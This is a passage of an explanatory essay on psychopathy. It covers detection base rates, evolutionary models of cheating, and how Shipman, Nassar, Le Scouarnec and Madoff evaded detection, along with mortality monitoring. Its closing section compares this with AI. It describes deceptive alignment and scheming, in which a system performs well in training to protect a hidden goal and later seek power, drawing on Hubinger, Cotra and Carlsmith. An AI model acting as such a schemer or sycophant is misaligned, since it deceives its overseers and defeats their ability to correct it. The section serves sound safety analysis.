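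The gap in surface area that Radecki and colleagues found was also about 0.4 (0.39), but it comes from comparing 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The comparison left out the 337 men who scored in between. An examiner would have to assess men in that range too, and they are the hardest to classify.

Screening job applicants is even harder because few of them are psychopathic. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are psychopathic, even a test with a gap of 1.0 would flag only two or three of them, along with about 50 applicants who are not psychopathic.

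To flag 80% of psychopathic people while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, a test would need a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores, which is larger than the difference in height between men and women. If several tests are combined and their errors are unrelated, the gap grows only with the square root of the number of tests. Four tests with a gap of 0.5 each would give a combined gap of 1.0, and reaching 2.5 would take 25 tests. In practice the gain would be smaller because the errors would overlap, since a calm person will tend to have both dry palms and a weak blink.

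All these figures apply only if the person being tested resembles the people in the studies, and a successful psychopath may not. In Ishikawa's small study, the psychopathic people without convictions had stronger heart-rate reactions to stress than the controls. A test that treated weak reactions as the warning sign would have rated them less suspicious than the controls.

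## Estimating when it pays a group to check for cheats

Interviews, references and brain scans take time or money, and most of the people an employer checks will not be psychopathic. If callous people are rare enough, a group does better to trust everyone and accept an occasional loss. But callous people do best when nobody is checking, so their numbers may grow until checking is worthwhile again. Some evolutionary psychologists think this is why psychopathy has survived.

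### Why exploiters might stay rare

In frequency-dependent selection, the advantage of a trait depends on how common it is. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, give the example of bluegill sunfish. Some males grow large and care for young, while smaller "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. Sneaking works only while there are plenty of caring males to take advantage of.

A person who exploits cooperative people may be in a similar position. When exploiters are rare, nearly everyone he meets is trustworthy and expects him to be too. As exploiters become more common, people grow wary, and he more often meets other exploiters, from whom he gains little.

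Mealey's *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995) bases a theory of psychopathy, which she calls sociopathy, on this idea. It starts from the economist Robert Frank's argument that a cheat gains by faking emotions such as remorse. People who feel guilt and love tend to cooperate even when they could gain by cheating, so others look for signs of these emotions when choosing a partner.

Mealey thought there were two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths inherit a temperament that leaves them without guilt, love or shame, and they make up a small, steady share of every society and social class. Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions and a weaker inherited tendency, but turn to cheating after a bad upbringing or when they cannot compete honestly. Their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions. Mealey expected almost all upper-class sociopaths, a group that would include many successful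 psychopaths, to be primary ones.

The journal published replies alongside her article. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, objected that a single trait in a single population cannot have two stable strategies. He also thought Mealey had read too much into the genetic evidence, since a heritability of about 60% still leaves a large role for the environment. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, doubted that natural selection could have favored specific acts such as spouse abuse, as Mealey's account seemed to require. They thought it might have favored a general tendency to undervalue other people, but said she had not explained how such a tendency would work in the mind. Anne Campbell pointed out that Mealey gradually shifted from discussing primary sociopaths to discussing chronic criminals in general, although Mealey had said that perhaps only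 a third of chronic criminals were sociopaths.

Later research has weakened the idea of a fixed, inborn type. Ene and colleagues describe a study in which harsh parenting in infancy predicted callousness at age three. They also describe studies in which an adoptive mother's warmth protected children with an inherited risk. Psychopathic traits also vary by degree, so there may be no separate group of cheats that natural selection keeps rare.

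### What a check is worth

Frank also modeled what happens when recognizing a cheat takes effort. Cooperators can choose to inspect a partner before dealing with him. When almost everyone is honest, the effort of inspection outweighs the losses it prevents, so people skip it and cheats prosper. Inspection becomes worth the effort when cheats are common, and cooperators then find one another and leave the cheats to deal only with each other. The population settles near the mix of cooperators and cheats at which inspection is just worth the effort.

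Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a partner uses 1 unit of a person's resources and always exposes a cheat, and that an undetected cheat takes 50 units from his victim. Over 100 deals, checking everyone uses 100 units. A person who checks nobody loses 150 units if 3 partners in 100 are cheats, but only 50 if 1 in 100 is. The two policies break even when 2 partners in 100 are cheats. In general, the break-even share of cheats is the units used by one check divided by the units lost to one undetected cheat.

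| Cost of checking one partner | Harm from an unnoticed cheat | Checking pays when cheats exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

When cheats make up less than 2% of the group, sensible people stop checking, and cheats can become more common again. Manson and colleagues thought the burden of detection might help psychopathic traits persist, since the more trusting judges in their study were less accurate about callous students.

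Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose the check catches only 80% of cheats and rejects 20% of honest partners, and that the group loses 5 units for each honest partner it rejects. The break-even share of cheats rises from 2% to about 4.9%. If only 1% of partners were cheats, each would have to do about 250 units of harm to make this check worthwhile.

Sharing information, by contrast, lowers the break-even share of cheats. If ten people are each about to deal with the same man, one accurate check can save them up to 500 units in total, and the break-even share falls to 0.2%. A person who considers only his own losses won't check until cheats reach 2%, so individuals check less than would be best for the group. This is a reason for a group to pay for shared records.

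In this model, heavier penalties alone don't keep the share of cheats down. Mealey recommended making punishment swift and nearly certain, because she thought sociopaths respond to the actual odds of getting caught. But the break-even share depends only on the cost of checking and the harm to victims, so if heavier penalties make cheats rarer, people check less until cheats return to about 2%. To keep the share lower, a group has to go on checking when it no longer seems worthwhile. With 1% cheats and the original accurate check, checking everyone leaves the group 50 units worse off per 100 deals than checking nobody.

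The 2% refers to partners who would cheat, not to psychopathic people. Plenty of people who cheat aren't psychopathic, and a callous person may deal honestly to protect his reputation. The model would give the same 2% if everyone cheated in one deal out of 50. Andrew Colman and Clare Wilson, who developed a similar model, thought it more likely that a few people are antisocial and the rest are not. A record of past cheating is useful for deciding how to check if the same few people do most of it, but not if everyone is equally likely to cheat next time.

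### Do psychopathic people cheat selectively?

Researchers often study cheating with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2.5 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

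In *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), Gervais, Kline and colleagues had students play a game of this kind after real conversations among three strangers. Students who scored higher for callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate with people who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common, such as a shared acquaintance. Gervais and colleagues concluded that mildly psychopathic people cheat selectively, when a relationship seems to have little value. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) reports their suggestion that selective cheating could succeed in more settings than constant exploitation.

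The same team then tested whether observers could tell which students would defect. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that the observers could not, and that they did not agree with one another either. This is a problem for Frank's theory, in which honest people recognize each other partly by their emotions. It also suggests that a useful check requires more than listening to someone chat.

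Other experiments have found less selective behavior. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, callous people offered strangers less money even when the stranger could punish them, though the money was imaginary. In *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal*, they made more unfair choices whether or not the other person could take revenge. We would expect a careful strategist to behave better when revenge was possible.

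Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, had 60 male students play 40 rounds with one partner for small sums of real money. Half had scored in the top quarter of a larger group on a psychopathy questionnaire, and half in the bottom quarter. The high scorers were not significantly more likely to defect. They defected without provocation 42% of the time, compared with 45% for the low scorers. But they retaliated more often, defecting after 78% of their partner's defections, compared with 68% for the low scorers.

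Balbuena and colleagues report that high scorers earned more than low scorers, except when they played each other. Frequency-dependent selection predicts this pattern, but it appeared only after statistical adjustments, including one for how often each player defected. The two groups' average totals were almost identical (73.5 and 74.0 points).

The researchers then used these rates of defection to simulate many generations, in which strategies that earned more became more common. A simulated high scorer earned 81 points against a low scorer and 75 against another high scorer, while a low scorer earned 80 and 74 respectively. The high scorer's advantage is one point against either type, so it doesn't shrink as high scorers spread, and nothing would keep them rare.

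The full simulations included a third strategy. In one version this was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, and it eliminated both human strategies in all 50 runs. In the other version, the researchers made tit-for-tat slightly less cooperative and slightly more forgiving, and the high scorers' strategy won all 50 runs. Psychopathic players thus either died out or took over, whereas the theory needs to explain how they remain a stable minority.

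*How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* (Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth, 2019) varied the share of players with high psychopathy scores. The experiment placed 190 students in rings, where each could repeatedly spend 10 points per neighbor to give both neighbors 60. Groups in which half the players had high scores cooperated less than groups with none. Groups with 20% did not differ significantly from groups with none, but only six groups had 20%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

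Students counted as high in psychopathy if they scored in the top quarter of a sample whose scores were unusually low. Fearless dominance was the only psychopathy scale linked to less cooperation (a correlation of −.16), while coldheartedness was unrelated to it (.05). The experiment may therefore show more about bold students than callous ones.

### Children, relationships and moving away

Natural selection favors a trait only if people who have it leave more descendants. *Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (Međedović and Hromatko, 2025) found almost no correlation (−.01) between psychopathy and number of children in a representative survey of 690 Croatian adults. Psychopathy predicted more children only after the study adjusted for age, sex, education and other traits, including sadism.

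Adjusting for age makes sense, since younger people have had less time to have children. Adjusting for sadism is more questionable. Sadism correlated .55 with psychopathy and was associated with having fewer children, so the adjusted result describes psychopathy with some of its cruelty removed. Ene and colleagues found that earlier results were also mixed. Psychopathy was linked to more children in some studies and fewer in others, and in some the link was positive only for the interpersonal traits. People with more impulsive and antisocial traits also tended to die younger, as did their children.

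Even a reliable correlation of zero between psychopathy and number of children would not refute Mealey's theory. If frequency-dependent selection has reached a balance, cheats and cooperators should leave the same number of descendants on average, because otherwise one group would still be growing. But a trait that doesn't affect reproduction would give the same result. A better test would be whether psychopathic people have more children in places where they are rare than in places where they are common, as they should if the theory is right.

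Short relationships fit the theory better, because a cheat does best if he leaves before his partner finds him out. Ene and colleagues cite several studies linking psychopathic traits to casual sex, brief relationships and little investment in partners or children. Khan, Brewer and colleagues, in *Students, sex, and psychopathy*, also link callous and manipulative traits to pursuing other people's partners. Studies that use the PCL-R are less convincing here, because the checklist itself gives points for promiscuity and short marriages. Short relationships also have simpler explanations, such as boredom or partners who leave.

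The theory also suggests that psychopathic people should move often, since people in a new town or workplace won't know their reputation. Ene and colleagues' review contains no direct evidence on this.

### Other explanations

Crusio (2004) argued in *The sociobiology of sociopathy* that at least one alternative to Mealey's theory explained her data equally well. Several explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

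| Explanation | Observations that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Cheating strategy | Psychopathic people have more children where they are rare, and exploit people who cannot easily retaliate. |
| Disorder | They show more signs of disrupted development, have fewer children, and harm relatives as readily as strangers. |
| Harmful mutations | They carry more rare, damaging mutations and leave fewer descendants, while new mutations keep replacing the lost ones. |
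| By-product of low fear or poor impulse control | Fearless or impulsive people are usually callous, and they exploit others even when it doesn't pay. |

The by-product explanation fits the experiments in which callous people were unfair even when they risked revenge. But fearless dominance is almost unrelated to empathy, so low fear alone doesn't seem to make people callous. Blair and Morton add that children learn to care about others mostly by noticing harm to victims, rather than by fearing punishment. Poor impulse control can't fully explain callousness either, because some callous people are self-disciplined.

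Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, tested the idea that psychopathy is a disorder by looking at handedness. Problems in early brain development make left- and mixed-handedness somewhat more common, and both are more common in people with schizophrenia. Pullman and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people and found no significant excess of left- or mixed-handedness among psychopathic people in the community, in prisons or in psychiatric hospitals.

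The handedness results are weak evidence against a disorder. People with schizophrenia differ from healthy people in handedness by only 0.24 standard deviations, and the margins of error in the community and hospital samples were wide enough to include a difference that large. Pullman and colleagues also report that offenders with more interpersonal and affective traits tended to be right-handed, which they see as partial support for the strategy explanation. But this tendency appeared only after they removed one study. When that study was included, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

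Evidence about victims is harder to explain if psychopathy is a disorder. Ene and colleagues describe a study of 289 violent men in which those with higher psychopathy scores on the PCL-R had attacked people less closely related to them. Sparing relatives would help a man's genes survive. But psychopathic men also commit more violence for gain, and robbers usually pick strangers, so the pattern may have nothing to do with protecting family.

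Small societies could provide a stronger test. Some hunter-gatherers live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share food and shun anyone who doesn't cooperate. News of a cheat travels quickly there, so checking takes very little effort. Ene and colleagues predict that psychopathic people in such groups would have fewer surviving children than others, but when they wrote their review, nobody had measured psychopathy in a small-scale society.

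## Learning from offenders who were trusted for years

In a camp of 30 people, everyone soon hears about a cheat, but in a hospital or a financial market word can take decades to spread, because the people who know different parts of the story may never meet. Harold Shipman, Larry Nassar, Joël Le Scouarnec and Bernard Madoff each did serious harm for years while patients, colleagues or clients trusted them. Official inquiries later worked out who had known what, and when.

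These cases are weak evidence about psychopathy itself. Most offenders like these have no public assessment for it, and their crimes can have other causes. Sexual attraction to children is not part of psychopathy, and a fraud may start as an attempt to hide a loss. The cases are also famous because the concealment lasted so long. If a hospital dismisses a surgeon after the first complaint, nobody holds a public inquiry. The four cases can therefore show how detection fails, but not how often it does.

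### Harold Shipman

Shipman was a family doctor in the north of England, first in Todmorden and then in Hyde. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) concluded that he had killed 215 patients over more than two decades. According to the inquiry's *Sixth Report*, its staff had examined 888 cases and found compelling evidence in 394 that he was not responsible. The inquiry also examined his early years as a hospital doctor, and its final estimate was about 250 victims, according to the Health Foundation.

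Shipman's patients adored him, although he had few friends, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll*. The rules on certifying deaths protected him even more. A doctor who had been treating a patient could certify the cause of death alone, so Shipman certified the deaths of patients he had murdered. A cremation required a second doctor's signature, but that doctor usually relied on the first doctor's account. In a later report, the Shipman Inquiry found that this system had neither deterred him nor detected his crimes.

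In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. A detective investigated, decided her concerns were unfounded and closed the case on April 17. The inquiry's *Second Report* names three patients whom Shipman killed after that date.

Shipman had killed more than 200 people before a clumsy forgery exposed him. His last victim was Kathleen Grundy, whose will left nearly everything to him. Her daughter, a solicitor, didn't believe her mother had written it and went to the police, who exhumed the body and found morphine. In January 2000 a jury convicted Shipman of 15 murders and of forging the will.

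### Larry Nassar

Nassar was a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team and for athletes at Michigan State University. He sexually assaulted girls and young women while pretending to treat them, sometimes with a parent in the room.

One gymnast later said she had told a Michigan State coach about Nassar in 1997. In 2014 a recent graduate complained to the university about him. Its investigators consulted medical specialists who knew him professionally, concluded that his treatment was legitimate, and let him go back to seeing patients.

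*FBI Agents Disregarded Gymnasts' Complaints About Nassar* (Radnofsky and O'Brien) reports that USA Gymnastics, the sport's national body, took athletes' complaints to the FBI's Indianapolis office on July 28, 2015. The DOJ OIG (2021), the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that senior officials there failed to respond properly. Meanwhile, the head of the office was talking to the president of USA Gymnastics about a job with the Olympic Committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that he later lied to the watchdog's investigators to play down his office's mistakes.

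USA Gymnastics turned to the FBI's Los Angeles office in 2016. ASIS International's *Report Finds Failure in FBI Response to Child Abuse* says agents there did more but were unsure whether Nassar had broken any federal law. Macur and Levenson (2021), in *Inspector General Says F.B.I. Botched Nassar Abuse Investigation*, put the total delay at more than a year. Around 70 athletes have said in civil lawsuits that he abused them during that time.

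Nassar's career ended in September 2016, when the Indianapolis Star published accusations by two former gymnasts. One of them had also gone to the university's police, who searched his home and found images of child abuse on hard drives he had thrown away. More than 150 women and girls later gave statements at one of his sentencing hearings.

The FBI promised to change its procedures, but the Justice Department's watchdog later reviewed more than 300 cases from 2021 and 2023 and found that agents were still not reporting all suspected child abuse, according to ABC News' *Justice Department watchdog finds flaws in FBI's reporting of sex crimes*.

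### Joël Le Scouarnec

Le Scouarnec was a surgeon in western France. In May 2025 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for raping or sexually assaulting 299 people between 1989 and 2014, and he admitted to all of it. According to PBS, the victims were 11 years old on average and most were sedated or unconscious, so some first learned of the assaults from the police.

In 2005 a court gave Le Scouarnec a four-month suspended sentence for possessing images of child abuse. The sentence did not restrict his work, and no rule required prosecutors to tell his employer. But Thierry Bonvalot, a psychiatrist at the hospital in Quimperlé, heard about the conviction from a colleague. Bonvalot told AFP in *'They knew'* that Le Scouarnec then described an operation on a young boy using sexual metaphors. Bonvalot asked him to resign. When Le Scouarnec refused, Bonvalot wrote to the hospital's director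 on June 14, 2006.

Two months later the hospital gave Le Scouarnec a permanent post. His official criminal record was still blank because the court had not updated it. The hospital also needed him. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, it was struggling to recruit, and its maternity unit, which depended on having surgeons, was at risk of closing.

A review by two committees of the French National Assembly (Commission des Affaires sociales et commission des Lois, 2026) describes what happened next. The local medical council, which can refer doctors for discipline, interviewed Le Scouarnec in November 2006. He told them he had asked for someone else to be present at his consultations, to protect himself. Some weeks later the council took up his case as its last item, four hours into a meeting. It voted 18 to 0, with one abstention, that looking at such images did not breach medical ethics.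 The committees caution that this account comes from press reports, because they could not get the official minutes.

In 2008 he moved to a hospital in Jonzac. He told its director about his trouble with the law, according to AFP, and worked there anyway. He was caught only in 2017, after he had retired, when a neighbor accused him of raping a child. Police searched his home and found notebooks in which he had described his assaults on patients in detail. The committees think the case would never have come to light without the notebooks.

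In one entry, which DW quotes from Le Monde, he called himself "a major pervert" and said he was "very happy about it." The diary shows that he knew what he was hiding, although a record of sexual fantasies is not a measure of callousness. In that awareness he was closer to the schemer described earlier than to Cleckley's imitator.

French authorities are still investigating who else was responsible. In July 2025 prosecutors opened an investigation into whether anyone had deliberately failed to prevent the crimes. In April 2026 the national medical council sent two members of the local council before a disciplinary panel. Le Quotidien du Médecin (2026) reports that by October doctors were petitioning for a judicial inquiry into the medical council. Government inspectors who examined how the council handles complaints concluded that the same failure could still happen.

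### Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying older investors with newer investors' money and inventing the trades on their statements. He said it began in the early 1990s, but others think it began much earlier. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

Madoff had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and sat on advisory committees of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that regulates financial markets. According to *The Madoff Case*, his firm's real trading business occupied two floors of a Manhattan office building, and he ran the fraud behind a locked door on the floor below.

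The SEC had plenty of warnings about Madoff. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's results. Madoff reported steady profits and almost no losing months. Markopolos worked out that the strategy Madoff described could not produce such results, and from 2000 onward he told the SEC so several times.

The SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, concluded that the agency had "more than ample information" from detailed complaints. It counted six serious complaints, three examinations and two investigations over 16 years. It found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff influenced the staff's work. Staff mostly asked Madoff for explanations and didn't check his answers with anyone else. In 2006 he gave them the number of his account at the clearing house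 that would have held his clients' shares. He expected them to call the clearing house and uncover the fraud within days, but they never did.

Madoff's scheme failed because the financial crisis led investors to try to withdraw more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, and they reported him.

### Unseen harm and dismissed complaints

| | Known duration | What protected him | Main warnings | What ended it |
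|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipman | 1975–1998 | Patients' trust, control of death certificates | A doctor, 1998 | A forged will |
| Nassar | 1990s–2016 | Medical authority, ties to elite sport | Athletes, from 1997 by one account; FBI told in 2015 | A newspaper story and a police complaint |
| Le Scouarnec | 1989–2014 | Sedated patients, a shortage of surgeons | A conviction in 2005, a psychiatrist's letter in 2006 | A neighbor's complaint and his own notebooks |
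| Madoff | Early 1990s or before, to 2008 | Standing in finance, steady profits | Complaints to the SEC from 1992 | A shortage of cash |

Shipman's murders mostly went unnoticed. He killed one patient at a time, usually an older one, and the death certificate gave a natural cause. No family could know how many other families had the same experience. Before 1998, someone would have had to count the deaths to detect the murders. Listening better would not have helped much, because hardly anyone was complaining.

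Nassar's victims saw what he was doing, and some of them said so. Markopolos couldn't see inside Madoff's office, but he correctly inferred the fraud from the returns Madoff reported. In both cases the people in charge had the important facts and explained them away, much like the companies that promoted managers whose colleagues rated them badly, and they would probably have dismissed more information too.

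Nobody at the Quimperlé hospital is known to have seen Le Scouarnec assault a patient, but the hospital and the medical council both knew he had been convicted over child sexual abuse images, which made an assault much more likely. The council considered whether looking at the images breached medical ethics, but the urgent question was whether he should be operating on children.

Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were, because people conducting an inquiry already know the man is guilty when they search the files for signs of it. The detective who heard from Reynolds had only one doctor's worry about another, and most such worries don't turn out to involve a murderer. This excuses some of the doubt but not the failure to check. The detective did not order toxicology tests or find out that Shipman had been convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed a drug addiction.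 Michigan State relied on people who knew Nassar to say whether his treatment was normal, and the SEC relied on Madoff to say whether his trades were real.

### Counting deaths

Reynolds had noticed that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. Statisticians have tested whether a routine calculation could have revealed the excess deaths earlier, without requiring anyone to judge the doctor's character.

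The first step is to estimate how many of a doctor's patients will die each year, based on their ages and sexes and the death rates of similar people elsewhere. A doctor with many patients over 80 should have more deaths than one with many students. The second step is to keep a running total of the difference between actual and expected deaths, because a high number in a single year may be due to chance.

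A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed a version for surgery that takes account of how ill each patient was. For yearly deaths, a chart designed to detect a doubled death rate can use this rule:

new score = old score + 0.69 × deaths − expected deaths

If the result is below zero, the score resets to zero. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, used because the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the death rate. The score shows how much better a doubled death rate explains the recent figures than a normal rate does. At 4.6, those figures are about 100 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one, so 4.6 is a reasonable place to set an alarm.

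Suppose a doctor should have 10 deaths a year. The table shows what happens if the actual number is the same every year.

| Deaths per year | Change in score per year | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.1 (the score stays at zero) | Never |
| 15 | +0.4 | Year 12 |
| 20 | +3.9 | Year 2 |
| 30 | +10.8 | Year 1 |

An innocent doctor's figures vary from year to year. If 17 patients die one year, the score rises to 1.8, but an ordinary year afterward brings it back to zero. A doctor who kills ten patients a year has too few ordinary years to bring his score back down. Because the score never falls below zero, a long good record also can't offset later deaths the way it can with colleagues who have trusted him for years.

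Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a closely related test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. It would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on which death records they used and which doctors they compared him with. Most of his known victims died after 1985, so the earlier alarm could have saved many lives. The later one would have come only about a year before his arrest.

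The same test would have raised an alarm in the early 1990s about heart surgery on babies at a hospital in Bristol, where too many were dying. The surgeons were not trying to kill anyone. The test can't distinguish malice from poor care, but patients need protection from both.

### Innocent doctors with high death rates

In *Following Shipman* (2003), a study funded by the Shipman Inquiry, Aylin and colleagues tried CUSUM charts on family doctors in five English health authorities. They linked deaths from 1993 to 1999 in the national death register to doctors' patient lists (Digital Health, *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work*, 2003). They allowed for the alarms that testing many doctors will produce by chance.

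With the charts set to detect a death rate four standard deviations above the average, they flagged 12 of 1,009 doctors. Shipman was one of them, but catching him at this setting also meant flagging the 11 others.

Such false alarms have more to do with which patients a doctor has than with bad luck. Mohammed Mohammed's team examined two doctors whose high death rates the inquiry had revealed, and found that both had many patients in nursing homes. An 85-year-old in a nursing home is much more likely to die within a year than one who does her own shopping, and adjusting for age does not account for this difference. Errors in patient lists can also cause false alarms, which is one reason Aylin and colleagues wanted better data before anyone relied on the charts.

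The result of one murderer among 12 flagged doctors also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose data that included Shipman. In a country with 30,000 family doctors, the same false-alarm rate would flag about 330 innocent ones. If one doctor in the country were a murderer, a flagged doctor would have about a 1 in 330 chance of being that person. Employers face the same base-rate problem when they screen job applicants.

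Anyone investigating an alarm should therefore start with the most ordinary explanations. Health officials in Northern Ireland have first checked for mistakes in the data, then looked at the patients, then at local services and how the practice works, and considered the individual doctor only at the end. Most alarms should be resolved at one of the early steps, before anyone has accused the doctor of anything.

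Catching another Shipman has become harder. Since 2004, English patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor, so a killer's patient deaths are counted together with his colleagues'. Practices also merge and split, so it is difficult to follow one for more than about three years. Later researchers found that over three years, the charts would reliably detect only a doctor who killed patients at home at a rate of about ten a year, which was Shipman's rate in the middle of his career. The charts would probably miss a doctor who killed three a year.

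The method also works only if somebody records the outcome. Every death produces a certificate, but the assaults by Nassar and Le Scouarnec on their patients produced no comparable record. Madoff's investors had figures to study, and Markopolos found the fraud in them, but Madoff had made the figures up.

### Putting complaints together

When harm leaves no statistical trace, complaints are the closest substitute for statistical evidence. They are more useful when someone collects them in one place. In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 10,000 doctors abuse patients, and each doctor works at three hospitals during a career. At each hospital, an abuser has a 40% chance of drawing a complaint and an innocent doctor has a 2% chance.

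| | Abusers | Innocent doctors | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint at the first hospital | 4 | 200 | 1 in 51 |
| Complaints at two or more hospitals | 3 or 4 | 12 | About 1 in 4 |

A hospital that sees only its own files has a 1 in 51 case, which is easy to dismiss. Someone who could see all three hospitals' files would have a much stronger case. Le Scouarnec benefited from moving because it split the evidence in this way. Combining evidence also helps explain why Nassar's accusers were taken more seriously once they found each other.

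The calculation assumes the complaints are independent. A second complaint prompted by a newspaper story or a rumor adds less evidence than it appears to. A doctor who often does intimate examinations may also get more complaints everywhere he works, even if he does them properly. Even in this favorable example, three quarters of the doctors with repeated complaints are innocent.

The response to a match should therefore depend on how much it would hurt an innocent person. A hospital could reasonably order a chaperone or a check of the records after one credible complaint, because neither does much damage. Suspension does far more damage, especially if it is long. French health agencies can suspend a doctor for up to five months, and the parliamentary committees want to let suspensions last until criminal proceedings end, which can take years. The agencies would also have to consider suspension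 at every stage of a criminal case, starting with the complaint. An innocent surgeon could be kept from working for several years, and some patients would have to find another surgeon.

The committees' other proposals are cheaper and would make employers less dependent on what candidates say about themselves. They want hospitals to check all health workers against the national register of sexual and violent offenders, at hiring and then perhaps every three years. The register includes people under investigation as well as those convicted, so the committees think a check would have revealed the risk to the hospital in Quimperlé when the ordinary criminal record was blank. They also want employers to be able to call a candidate's previous employers without his consent, which French courts have treated as unfair.

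People also have to be willing to complain. The committees heard from doctors who had reported suspected abuse of child patients by relatives and then faced disciplinary action from the medical council. The committees recommend protecting anyone who reports in good faith and setting up a unit in each hospital, independent of its managers, to receive reports. Such a unit would receive more true reports but also more false and mistaken ones, so it would need enough staff to clear wrongly accused people quickly.

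## Deciding whether the comparison with deceptive AI holds

Developers of AI systems have a problem similar to that of a hospital with a well-liked surgeon. They can see how a system has behaved so far, but they also need to know how it will behave when nobody can correct it. Some writers think psychopathic people show why a good record isn't enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards an AI system for its outward behavior.
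2. The same good behavior can come from concern for people or from a calculation that it pays.
3. Some people have learned the behavior without the concern.
4. So good behavior in an AI system is weak evidence that it has good values.

"Good values" here means a disposition to treat people well across situations, including ones where this brings no reward. A system could have that disposition whether or not it is conscious.

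Step 3 is true if it means only that such people exist, but step 4 depends on a stronger claim. Good behavior is weak evidence of good values only if systems with bad values would behave almost as well, and a few human examples can't show how often they would.

### What deceptive alignment is

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring the outputs of a network of adjustable numbers and letting an algorithm change the numbers to raise the score. This process may produce a system that pursues a goal, meaning that it picks actions by how well they lead to some outcome. Nobody chose that goal directly, so it may differ from the one the developers intended.

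Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that aims to light the lamp and one that aims to press the button will both press the button as often as they can, so we can't tell from their behavior which goal either one has.

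Neither of those systems is hiding anything. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves as its trainers want because doing so serves a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three.

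The example works only if the robot's goal covers future runs and the robot knows what training selects for, expects the threat of change to end, and expects pretending to protect its goal. If it gave the goal only a 30% chance of surviving training, it could expect 0.9 visits to B by pretending, fewer than the one it gets by going there immediately.

In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term, or schemers, who want the company for themselves. The child can't read résumés or check references, and all three types can do well in any interview or work trial the child could design.

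Cotra also describes how a schemer might arise. A system in training to design drugs first develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry, because that understanding nearly always improves its drugs. Later it learns enough about the world to realize that it is in training and that its developers wanted something else. It then acts like a saint so that they won't remove that drive. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses her three types of applicant and identifies deceptive alignment with the schemer.

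A sycophant can do serious harm without any such plan. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial advice system steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent and the customers approve.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids the term "deceptive alignment" because people use it for several things, including an AI system that pretends to have better motives than it does and one that understands its training and aims for a high score. He reserves "scheming" for a system that aims for a high score in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Some schemers, like the robot on the grid, do this partly to protect their goals from training.

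Carlsmith personally estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than a person would scheme, if developers train it by standard methods and it understands its situation. He worries mainly because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to perform well in training, whereas only a few goals would make it do so honestly. But training might keep changing a schemer's goals despite the pretense. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which might lower its score enough for training to select against it.

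### Amoral yet rational

In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) describes both AI systems and psychopaths as "amoral yet rational." In her view, neither has moral emotions such as guilt or compassion, but both can find effective ways to reach a goal, and both can fake empathy. The psychopaths she has in mind are callous and manipulative but not impulsive.

Nerantzi admits that psychopathic people and AI systems lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopathic person is conscious and could in principle feel guilt, while there isn't enough evidence that AI systems can feel anything. She thinks the comparison is still useful for asking whether an agent without moral emotions can be responsible for a crime. The law generally doesn't excuse psychopathic offenders, but most scholars think AI systems can't be responsible for anything. Anyone who holds both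 views has to explain the difference.

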